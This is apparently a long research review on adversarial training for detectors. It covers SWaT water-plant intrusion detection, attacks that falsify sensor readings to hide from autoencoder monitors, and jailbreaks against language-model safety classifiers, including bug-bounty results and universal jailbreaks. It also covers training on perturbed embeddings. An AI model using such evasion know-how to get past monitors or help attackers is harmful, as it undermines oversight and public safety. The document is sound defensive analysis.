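Mustafa and colleagues stress that they never trained the classifiers directly on the attack data. This is true of the exact rows, but the crafted examples came from the same file as the test data.

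JSMA probably started from a random quarter of the data, although the paper doesn't say so. The number of examples, 112,480, is a quarter of 449,919, rounded up, and machine-learning software often sets aside a random quarter by default. That quarter would contain about 13,500 attack rows and 99,000 normal ones, so most of the "attack" examples would be altered versions of normal operation.

In that case, every attack in the test also contributed rows to the training data. Attack 28 would have contributed about 9,000, and even an attack of less than two minutes about 25. Rows recorded a second apart are usually almost identical, and JSMA is designed to change only a few of the 51 values. Many test rows would therefore have been near-copies of training rows, with a few values altered.

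This is called data leakage, which means that information about the test data reaches the model during training. The neural network that guided JSMA may also have caused leakage, because it needed examples of attacks to learn how they differ from normal operation, and the only labelled attacks in the two files are the ones in the test.

But leakage usually makes results look too good, so it can't explain why the random forest found nothing. Forests normally do very well when the test contains near-copies of training rows. Perhaps JSMA left values in the crafted rows that never occur in real ones, such as a pump that is partly on. A forest could then learn to recognise JSMA's edits rather than attacks on the plant. This would happen most easily if Mustafa and colleagues labelled every crafted row as an attack, including the altered normal rows, but they don't say how they labelled them.

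Mustafa and colleagues present the method as a way to improve detectors without training them on attack data, but they needed a file of recorded attacks to craft the adversarial examples. A plant with such a file could train its detector directly on those attacks.

### Detectors that had never seen an attack

Researchers have also built SWaT detectors from normal operation alone. These learn to predict the plant's readings, or learn what normal readings look like, and raise an alarm when the real ones differ too much. They provide a natural baseline:

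| Detector | Attack rows flagged | F1 | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting with JSMA examples, best result | 63% | 0.77 | not reported |
| Inoue and colleagues, neural network | 68% | 0.80 | 13 of 36 |
| Inoue and colleagues, one-class support vector machine | 70% | 0.80 | 20 of 36 |
| Shalyga and colleagues, neural network | 70% | 0.81 | 25 of 34 |
| Kim and colleagues, neural network | not reported | not reported | 29 of 36 |

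All three detectors with a published F1 scored slightly higher than gradient boosting without any crafted examples, but they raised more false alarms. Inoue's support vector machine flagged about 0.8% of normal data, and gradient boosting flagged none.

The comparison is rough, partly because Inoue and colleagues gave their detectors an advantage by choosing some settings based on what worked best on the attack data. The counts of detected attacks also follow different rules. For Inoue's detectors, the table counts an attack as detected if the detector flagged any part of it, and in four cases the support vector machine flagged less than 4% of the attack. Kim and colleagues count an alarm as a detection up to 15 minutes after an attack has ended, because the plant may still be recovering.

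Still, the last column varies far more than the others. The neural networks of Inoue and Shalyga have nearly the same F1, but one detected 13 attacks and the other 25.

### Holding out whole attacks

To find out whether JSMA training helps against unseen attacks, researchers would have to hold out whole attacks. For each attack in turn, they would remove its rows from the data used to train the neural network, craft the adversarial examples and train the final classifier, and then test the classifier on that attack. Similar attacks would have to be held out together, because otherwise the test attack would closely resemble one in the training data. For example, attacks 11 and 40 both set FIT-401 to zero, and attacks 14 and 17 both try to keep the same valve from opening.

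In *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), Kus, Wolsing and colleagues did a similar experiment with data from a small gas pipeline, covering 35 types of attack in seven categories. They trained three kinds of detector without one category and measured how many packets from that category each detector still flagged.

The random forest caught 97.8% of malicious parameter commands when it had trained on them and 2.2% when it hadn't. A recurrent neural network's detection rate for another category fell from 90.3% to 6.3% when that category was left out of training. But both models caught almost all attacks with malicious function codes without training on them.

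They also left one attack at a time out of training. Three of the attacks replace the pressure reading with random values. The detectors caught such an attack without training on it when the values were absurd, such as $6.9 \times 10^{31}$, but detection dropped sharply when the values were mostly within the normal range. A detector may therefore seem to generalise because some of the unseen attacks are crude.

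None of these detectors was trained on JSMA examples, so the experiment doesn't show that Mustafa's method would fail. It does show how much a random split can overstate a detector's performance. Recent SWaT studies still use random splits. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), for example, divides the same 449,919 rows at random for most of its detectors. It fits them to normal rows only, but sets their alarm thresholds with labelled rows that may come from the same attacks as the test rows. For another detector it keeps the data in time order, which it rightly describes as stricter.

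A later recording would avoid the problem. iTrust released one from July 2019 with six attacks in an hour, and SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists SWaT recordings up to March 2026. A detector trained on the 2015 data might do badly on these simply because the plant has changed, so researchers would need to check its false alarm rate on the newer normal data.

### Counting attacks instead of rows

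An operator cares whether an alarm comes during each attack and how soon, and row counts measure neither. Shalyga's detector took 19 minutes to flag attack 28 and so missed only 3% of that attack's rows, but many other attacks lasted less than 19 minutes. According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data sets for industrial control systems, most studies still score each row or short window separately, and few consider the timing of attacks.

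Garg and colleagues propose a composite F1, which combines the usual precision with the share of attacks detected. If gradient boosting caught only attack 28, its composite F1 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.77. If it caught half of the 36 attacks, the score would be 0.67. Mustafa and colleagues could calculate the score from their existing predictions.

A popular alternative called point adjustment makes the problem worse. It counts every row of an attack as detected if the detector flagged any of them, so one chance alarm during attack 28 would make all 35,900 rows count as detected. Garg and colleagues found that a detector raising random alarms got an adjusted F1 of 0.96 on one data set. *PhaseNet++* (2026), a SWaT detector, reports unadjusted results for separate windows of time.

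Other recent work looks at attacks individually. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) groups the labelled rows into 35 continuous attacks, including the ten-hour one. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) measures the detection delay on attack 41, in which the LIT-301 reading slowly falls. Its detector raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88 and 112.5 seconds for two older detectors. Detection delay is a useful measure, but one attack is a very small sample.

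*Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) recommends separate scores for different kinds of behaviour, such as gradual drift, sudden jumps and rapid switching of actuators. Separate scores would suit the SWaT data because Inoue and colleagues found that their detectors had trouble with gradual changes and unusual actuator movements, while their neural network usually caught sensors stuck at an abnormal value.

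False alarms also need careful counting, because the plant doesn't return to normal as soon as an attack ends. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) shows that after attack 30, which aimed to empty the first tank, the water level took a long time to return to its usual cycle. An alarm during that period counts as false, although an operator might well want it. Gradient boosting raised no alarms even in these recovery periods, so it may recognise a few specific patterns rather than abnormal operation in general.

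### Does JSMA add anything?

Even with better scoring, researchers would need to separate the effect of JSMA from the effect of the attack data it starts from. They could train the same classifier on three versions of the same attack rows, always together with the same normal data:

- the rows as recorded
- the rows with random changes, matched to JSMA's in number and size
- the rows after JSMA

If the recorded rows work as well as the JSMA rows on held-out attacks, there is no need to craft rows. If randomly changed rows work as well, the derivatives don't matter, and a defender doesn't need the neural network used to compute them. The power-grid study lacked the same controls.

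JSMA quite possibly made the training data worse. The forest that detected none of the attack rows had trained only on crafted ones, and forests trained on recorded attacks usually recognise other recorded attacks, as the gas-pipeline results show.

### Hiding an attack from the detector

Since the 2015 recordings, other researchers have tried to evade SWaT detectors, for instance in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) and *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025). *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) focuses on what an attacker can do in a real plant.

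In their scenario, the attacker is already disturbing the physical process and wants to hide it by falsifying the readings that the detector receives. The detector is an autoencoder, which, like Kitsune, learns to reconstruct normal data and reconstructs abnormal data poorly. If the real readings are $x_i$ and the network's versions are $\hat{x}_i$, the alarm goes off when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 > \tau.$$

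The attacker may control only some of the sensors, such as those in one pumping station, and the readings in a plant depend on one another. Suppose an attacker drains a tank and makes its level sensor report a steady level. The flow meters still show more water leaving than entering, which contradicts the reported level.

For this reason, replaying old readings works badly. Erba and colleagues found that replay set off more alarms unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, although researchers often assume it is a very strong attack.

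They designed two better attacks. In the white-box version, the attacker finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values within its normal range, and keeps one that lowers the error. This repeats until the alarm stops or the attempts run out. Like JSMA, the attack changes a few well-chosen features, but it finds them by trial and error instead of using derivatives.

The black-box attacker, who can't query the detector, records normal traffic and trains another autoencoder on it. The attacker then passes the abnormal readings through that network, rounds on-off values so that each pump is either on or off, and sends the more normal-looking output to the detector. Altering the readings takes milliseconds, which is fast enough for a live attack, and Erba and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a real testbed. It also worked against two other types of neural network.

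The tests used a simulated water network and WADI, a real water-distribution testbed at the same university as SWaT. On WADI, changing the readings of 4 of 82 sensors reduced the share of attack rows that the detector flagged from 68% to 12%. The 68% is close to what the best SWaT detectors achieve, so a good result on recorded attacks is weak evidence that a detector would catch an attacker who alters sensor readings to hide the attack.

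Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't apply to detectors that learn only from normal data, because the defender has no examples of attacks. Mustafa's classifiers learn from both normal and attack data, so this objection doesn't apply to them. Researchers could test them by giving an attacker full access to the hardened classifier and letting the attacker conceal each held-out SWaT attack by changing the sensor readings of a single stage. With small changes, the trial-and-error search would work on gradient boosting, using the classifier's estimated probability of an attack instead of the reconstruction error. There would be real evidence for the method if the classifier trained on JSMA rows caught more of these concealed attacks than those trained on recorded or randomly altered rows, with no more false alarms.

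## Classifiers that screen text for language models

The researchers who attacked the SWaT plant wanted to disturb its water, not to evade a learned detector. AI companies, by contrast, have paid people to evade the safety monitors of language models. Many of these monitors are classifiers that read the user's messages and the model's replies. They exist because of jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

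The best-documented monitors were trained mostly on examples that language models had generated. This is the hardest of the four tests because people attack a detector that was trained on synthetic attacks. The monitors did better than most of the detectors in earlier sections, but people still broke several versions, usually after tens of hours of work.

### From pixels to words

An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount the way they can change a pixel's brightness. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) looked for a way around this in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They attacked a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network reads text word by word and carries information from each step to the next. JSMA's forward derivative only worked for networks without loops, so they unrolled the loop into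 a chain with one copy of the network per word and applied the chain rule to that.

The network represents each word as an embedding of 128 numbers. The derivatives show whether to raise or lower each number, but hardly any point in the embedding space corresponds to a word. The attack therefore searches a dictionary of 10,000 words for the word whose embedding lies most nearly in the right direction, substitutes it for the original, and continues with other words until the label changes.

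The attack fooled the network on all of the roughly 2,000 training reviews by replacing, on average, about 9 of a review's 71 words. The network had classified all of these reviews correctly before the attack, but it was right on only 78% of new reviews. The published algorithm doesn't specify how to choose which word to replace, although the purpose of JSMA's saliency map was to choose features. The replacements also ignore grammar. In one negative review, the attack changed the opening "I wouldn't rent this one" to "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". A reader would still take the review as negative, but would notice the odd wording.

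*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) again ranked possible changes by their estimated effect. It attacked a news classifier that reads individual characters, and gave each possible character its own yes-or-no input, much as researchers do with the services in NSL-KDD. Swapping one character for another turns one input off and another on. The estimated gain for the attacker is the derivative for the new character minus the derivative for the old one, so one calculation ranks every possible swap.

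The attack succeeded on 98% of articles, and people could still sort the altered articles into topics almost as well as before (a median of 85.7% correct, down from 87.5%). Ebrahimi and colleagues then compared several kinds of adversarial training:

| Training | Error on unaltered articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 98.2% |
| With random character changes | 8.6% | 95.6% |
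| With noise added to the embeddings | 8.0% | 87.4% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.7% | 69.3% |

Unlike the power-grid and water-plant studies, this experiment tested random changes as a control. They barely helped, so the derivatives mattered here. Altered text also gave more protection than altered embeddings, which correspond to no text. But more than two thirds of attacks still succeeded, probably because the training used a faster, weaker version of the attack than the test did.

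Fooling a classifier by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed at most two replacements per sentence, and only ones that should preserve the meaning, such as "terrific" for "good". They found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences their classifier had got right. The synonym attacks in Dyrmishi's experiments were far more effective, so the tight limit on the number of changes must explain part of the low success rate.

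### JSMA's assumptions in a chat window

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can't compute the derivatives of its monitor, and would have trouble building a good substitute without similar training data. But they usually notice when the monitor blocks a reply, so they can learn a lot by trial and error, which is how most human jailbreakers seem to work. The sender of network traffic seldom gets such feedback.

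JSMA also selects from a fixed list of features, such as the 784 pixels of an image or the 41 properties of a connection. A prompt has no such list, because the attacker can add ten pages, switch to another language or spread a request over several messages. Counting changed features is therefore of little use, since translating a request changes every word but not its meaning.

The attacker also has no reason to keep changes small. In the digit attack, the altered image had to resemble the original, whereas a jailbreaker can write a prompt from scratch. This is a problem for adversarial training, which needs a set of allowed changes, $\mathcal{S}$. For text, $\mathcal{S}$ would have to contain every wording that gets a harmful answer out of the model, and nobody knows how to specify that set.

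As with intrusion detectors, an attack on a language model must still do its harm after it is altered to evade the classifier, which helps the defender. A jailbreak is only useful if the model's answer is good, and disguising a request can make the answer worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, tested two disguises on the company's model Claude Opus 4. Its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and 32% with the other. The large difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

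JSMA attacks a model that doesn't change. A company can retrain its monitor while people are attacking it, although most of the tests below kept the monitor fixed.

### The injury classifier

One earlier project used human attackers for adversarial training, though not on a chatbot. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. One language model continued short stories by a sentence, and a classifier had to reject every sentence in which a character got hurt. They chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for failures that must never happen, not even once. (Dinan and colleagues had already used adversarial examples written by people to harden a classifier of offensive speech.)

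Their classifier started from about 166,000 labelled story excerpts. They then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted (about 1,500 training examples).
2. A language model, GPT-3, paraphrased these passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that also fooled the classifier (about 12,500, after people had labelled them).
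3. Contractors rewrote passages with the help of a software tool (about 4,900).

The tool closely resembles JSMA. It highlighted the words for which the classifier's output had the steepest gradient. When the contractor clicked on any word, it listed replacements ranked by how much they lowered the score. The contractor decided which to use and made sure that somebody in the story still got hurt, a judgement that an algorithm following derivatives can't make.

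The table shows the average time that contractors needed to find one new adversarial example:

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the attackers' work. The examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which is some evidence that the training didn't create many new weak spots.

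But 26 minutes is short if a single failure is supposed to be a catastrophe. The contractors also used the same methods as in training, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise their habits. When the researchers attacked it with different tactics, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had.

On ordinary story excerpts, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages, too few to compare the versions, and rejected about a quarter of harmless ones. The rejections were not a problem here because the story model could write another sentence, but users of a chatbot would not tolerate so many rejections.

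### Turning rules into training examples

Contractors are slow and expensive, and few of them could write realistic requests about, say, chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had language models write nearly all the attacks instead. Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wanted to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They proceeded as follows:

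1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of the method, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model without safety training wrote requests in every category, and then answers to them.
3. Software multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often with several changes at once.
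4. Another model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented further attacks.
5. The researchers added harmless material and trained the classifiers on all of it.

The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones. A classifier that only saw dangerous chemistry during training might learn to block chemistry.

Step 3 widens the training data roughly as a larger $\mathcal{S}$ would, but every example is a text somebody could send. When Sharma and colleagues added more kinds of rewriting, detection generally improved at the same false alarm rate. More training data and larger classifiers also helped. The benefit of variety fits the results on Android malware, where training on varied attacks gave better protection than training on repetitive ones.

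One classifier screens the prompt and another screens the reply. The second has to run while the model is still writing, because users see the text as it is produced. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

Suppose the estimates after three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. The reply stops at the second token, and the lower estimate that would have followed makes no difference. What counts is the highest estimate so far, so training should work on that. But then only one token in the text affects the training at a time, which makes it unstable. Sharma and colleagues start with the separate estimates and gradually move to the maximum:

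$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_k) + \omega \max_{\tau \le k} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score after token $k$, $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training.

### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten of the test's forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours over two months, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

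A language model graded each answer by comparing it with answers from a model that had no safeguards. None of the 113 reports got half of the usual detail on all ten questions. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions. A software error made one report appear to succeed completely, because it let the model keep writing for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged its reply.

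The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. A detector that flags everything is perfectly robust, so refusing this much traffic makes robustness easier to achieve. The result is still informative, because refusing 44% of conversations at random would not have stopped persistent attackers for two months. But it doesn't show that a monitor with a refusal rate people would tolerate could do the same.

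Sharma and colleagues also argue that partial success is of little use to an attacker whose project has many steps. They assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful red-teamer, so an attacker would get detailed answers to all ten steps of a process only 0.6% of the time. They call this calculation illustrative, which seems right, because it assumes that the steps are independent. An attacker with a universal jailbreak could get answers to every question. Some questions were also much easier than others, with more than 30 reports containing an answer to the easiest and four containing an answer to the hardest.

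### A version people could use

The second system in the same paper refuses far less, but paid red-teamers did not attack it in that study. It used smaller classifiers and a constitution about chemical weapons only. It is easy to mix up the two sets of results:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | about 183 people, over two months | prompts generated by software |
| Result | no universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attempts succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
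| Refusals of ordinary traffic | about 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The later version also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

In the attack tests, Sharma and colleagues used some kinds of rewriting and some jailbreaks that they had left out of training. This resembles a change of crafting method, the second of the four tests, more than an attack by people. They also used their collection of jailbreak attempts to choose the classifiers' thresholds, which may have made the result look slightly better than it would be on new attacks.

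### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to break it. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in order. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. Most of the successful strategies disguised the request or the answer in some way. (Anthropic's later summary mentions one universal jailbreak in "a bug bounty program". This is presumably the one from the public challenge, since the earlier programme found none.)

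The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have updated them or investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them. But real attackers are not limited to a week, and once one person has found a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

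This is also why the 4.4% figure is of little use on its own. A monitor can block more than 95% of attempts and still let an attacker who keeps trying get everything they want.

### Reading the prompt and the reply together

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that neither classifier detected, because each screened only half of the conversation. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which processes the reply together with the prompt. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they built two more efficient systems in which a small model screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the last version, the first screening uses the guarded model's internal activations, which requires almost no extra compute.

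People attacked all four systems for bounties of up to $25,000 or $35,000. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets at least half of the usual detail on more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Computing cost of the classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
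| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

(The costs are relative to the separate classifiers. The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the two-stage system's figures as its main results, so different numbers circulate under the same title.)

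If the separate classifiers still added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the counts are so small. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Its advantage over the exchange classifier is smaller still, and could easily be luck. The evidence is better for exchange classifiers in general. The last three systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. (These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, since one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea.)

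The rules also changed for the last two systems. Red-teamers got practice questions with the grading criteria and larger rewards for universal jailbreaks. Both changes should have made them more effective, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused even less. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries. If only a handful of those queries are dangerous, nearly all the refusals are false alarms, as in Axelsson's example, although at this rate few users would ever see one.

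### What the bounty hunters missed

Red-teamers in the bounty programme found four universal jailbreaks against the separate classifiers, which took an average of 27 hours by their own estimate. They found one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the other two systems, so the two-stage system looked safe by this measure.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Participants in the programme had sent it more than half a million queries without finding one. So the result depends heavily on who is attacking, as it did for the injury classifier.

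This makes the final system's record harder to interpret. Bounty hunters spent about 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak, but they had found none for the two-stage system either. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI also red-teamed versions of these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank all three but don't report their results or say whether any of them were the experts in the footnote. Testing the final system with attackers as skilled as those experts would be much more informative than another thousand hours of the bounty programme.

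The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in the final system needed 30 hours, less than a working week.

### Learning from the first successful attack

If skilled attackers will probably get through eventually, a company can try to limit how long each method works. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a monitor can learn from a single successful jailbreak.

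Peng and colleagues used six known jailbreak strategies and gave the defender one example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, in the same style but with different harmful requests, and the defender retrained an existing monitor on these imitations and harmless prompts. They call this "proliferation". It resembles the augmentation in *Constitutional Classifiers*, except that it starts from an attack that has already worked.

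The retrained monitor cut the success rate of the same six strategies by a factor of more than 240. Against variants it had not seen, such as the same kind of disguise with a different code, the factor was still more than 15. Most of the reduction came from the imitations. When the monitor was trained on only the original examples, repeated many times, the average success rate over both tests was 12%. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3%.

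They also tried a defence in which a language model writes text patterns that match the observed attacks, much like the signatures in older intrusion detection systems. The defence did very well against the same attack strategies but considerably worse against variants of them.

The unseen attacks were variants of strategies that the monitor had trained on, so the factor of 15 doesn't apply to completely new strategies. The test attacks also seem to have been fixed in advance, without anyone searching for weak spots in the retrained monitor. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks to exploit it. They found that the number of refusals hardly rose, but they measured this on the same collection of conversations that supplied the harmless training examples, so the true increase could be larger.

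Rapid response only works if the company notices the first successful attack, which is hard because the monitor has just missed it. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check, perhaps by people, finds harmful replies afterwards. The method works better against attackers who need weeks of help with a complicated process, since they may lose access halfway through. If one answer is enough to do the damage, retraining comes too late.

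## Training on perturbed internal states, and probes that read them

The monitors in the previous section learned from text that somebody could send. Some defences instead train language models on numerical changes to their internal states that no written prompt produces. Training on similarly impossible feature vectors did little for malware detectors, but in 2024 two groups found that training on these internal changes made language models much harder to jailbreak. Later work has confirmed part of this result and found a large gap in it.

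### Embeddings and activations

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned list of numbers. Nearly all points in the embedding space correspond to no token. The model's layers then run in order, and each computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, which also depend on the tokens before it.

When Papernot and colleagues attacked the film-review classifier, they had to find a real word near the point their derivatives suggested. A defender who is training a model can skip that search and use the point itself:

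1. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y$ and a refusal $r$.
2. Use derivatives to find a small change $\delta$ to the request's embeddings $E(x)$ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible.
3. Keep the change in place and adjust the model's weights so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

If $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, step 2 looks for

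$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} \log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to token $i$ and $\epsilon$ is its largest permitted size. Step 3 then lowers

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid E(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta^*).$$

This is adversarial training in the strict sense, because the training procedure computes each change against the current model. A model could satisfy step 3 by refusing everything, so the defender usually also trains it on ordinary conversations.

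### Protection against written jailbreaks

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on perturbed token embeddings. Each token's embedding could move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. The models were then tested on 40 harmful requests, which three programs turned into jailbreaks. One program, GCG, uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the request, and another, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite it.

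Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), made every model more robust on average, although PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2, an older method that trains on real GCG strings. R2D2 needs about 2,570 passes through the model to craft one example, compared with 20 for CAT.

A variant called CAPO stopped every attack on one small model, Phi-3-mini, but the test used only 40 requests. An attack that works on 5% of requests would still fail on all 40 about one time in eight.

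As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues trained another model, Gemma, in the same way but without changing the embeddings, and it became no more robust. Across versions of Gemma, robustness to embedding changes and robustness to GCG had a correlation of 0.99, but the reported p-value is consistent with a sample of only four versions.

Some of the protection was superficial. Nearly all the training requests were commands, and the models partly learned to refuse commands in general. They refused some harmless ones and answered some harmful requests phrased in other ways.

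Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the activations as well. They expected deeper layers to represent more abstract ideas, so that training there might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. Their attack altered four layers at once, with a separate L2 limit for each, and only at the tokens of the prompt. The table shows how often jailbreaks worked on Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model:

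| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With changes to embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

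Ordinary refusal training accounts for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which it made more successful. This differs from the Gemma control, so how much the internal changes add probably depends on the model and the rest of the training. The last column combines embedding and activation changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the activation changes. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

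The true success rates may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the "successes" their automatic grader counted were mistakes. They still found jailbreaks by hand.

### The cost in usefulness

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, repeated CAT on six models with six attacks. The attacks succeeded less often in 35 of the 36 model-attack pairs. On Mistral, for instance, GCG's success rate fell from 74.6% to 7.4%.

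They also had a language model compare each model's answers to ordinary questions with those of an older reference model. The original Mistral won 91% of these comparisons, and the hardened one won 16%. A model that answers badly in general will also give fewer useful answers to harmful requests, so Mistral's robustness is less impressive than it looks. Qwen 2.5 is a better example, because its win rate fell only from 91% to 77% while GCG's success rate against it dropped from 71% to 21%.

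Fu and Wang also offer a theory of why changes to embeddings should help against changes to the input. They study a much simpler model, a linear transformer that learns a regression task from examples in its prompt. If the attacker can change $M$ of the $N$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, the error $R$ satisfies

$$R \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

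where the $\sigma_i$ (the singular values) measure how much the embedding step stretches its input in different directions. Training with a larger $\epsilon$ makes the first term smaller, so the guarantee improves.

This fits the experiments, but the simple model can also become robust in a useless way, by no longer responding to its input. For a fixed embedding matrix, the trained model's predictions shrink towards zero for every input as $\epsilon$ grows, so an attacker can do little to change them.

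Their theory led them to add a term that makes the $\sigma_i$ more equal. This nearly doubled the win rates of Mistral and Vicuna, but lowered Llama 3.1's from 46% to 30%. They had also given the safety part of the training less weight (0.1 instead of 0.5), which may explain some of the gains.

### The gap between internal changes and prompts

Steering perturbs a model's internal states by adding a fixed vector to its activations to change its behaviour. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that the resulting activations almost never match those produced by any prompt.

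A model has a maximum prompt length, so it can accept only finitely many prompts, and the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Steering moves one of these points, and the moved point matches another only if the distance between them is zero. That distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, and such a function, unless it is zero everywhere, is zero only on a set of probability zero. So almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the steered activations.

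They tested this on three models with up to about a billion parameters. An existing algorithm can recover a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It worked on unaltered activations, but on steered ones it failed at the first token every time. The closest prompt it found was usually the original, to which the model gave its normal answer.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it is only about exact matches. It applies even to a random change of one part in a billion, which would hardly affect the model's behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the open question of whether some prompt gets close enough to have the same effect.

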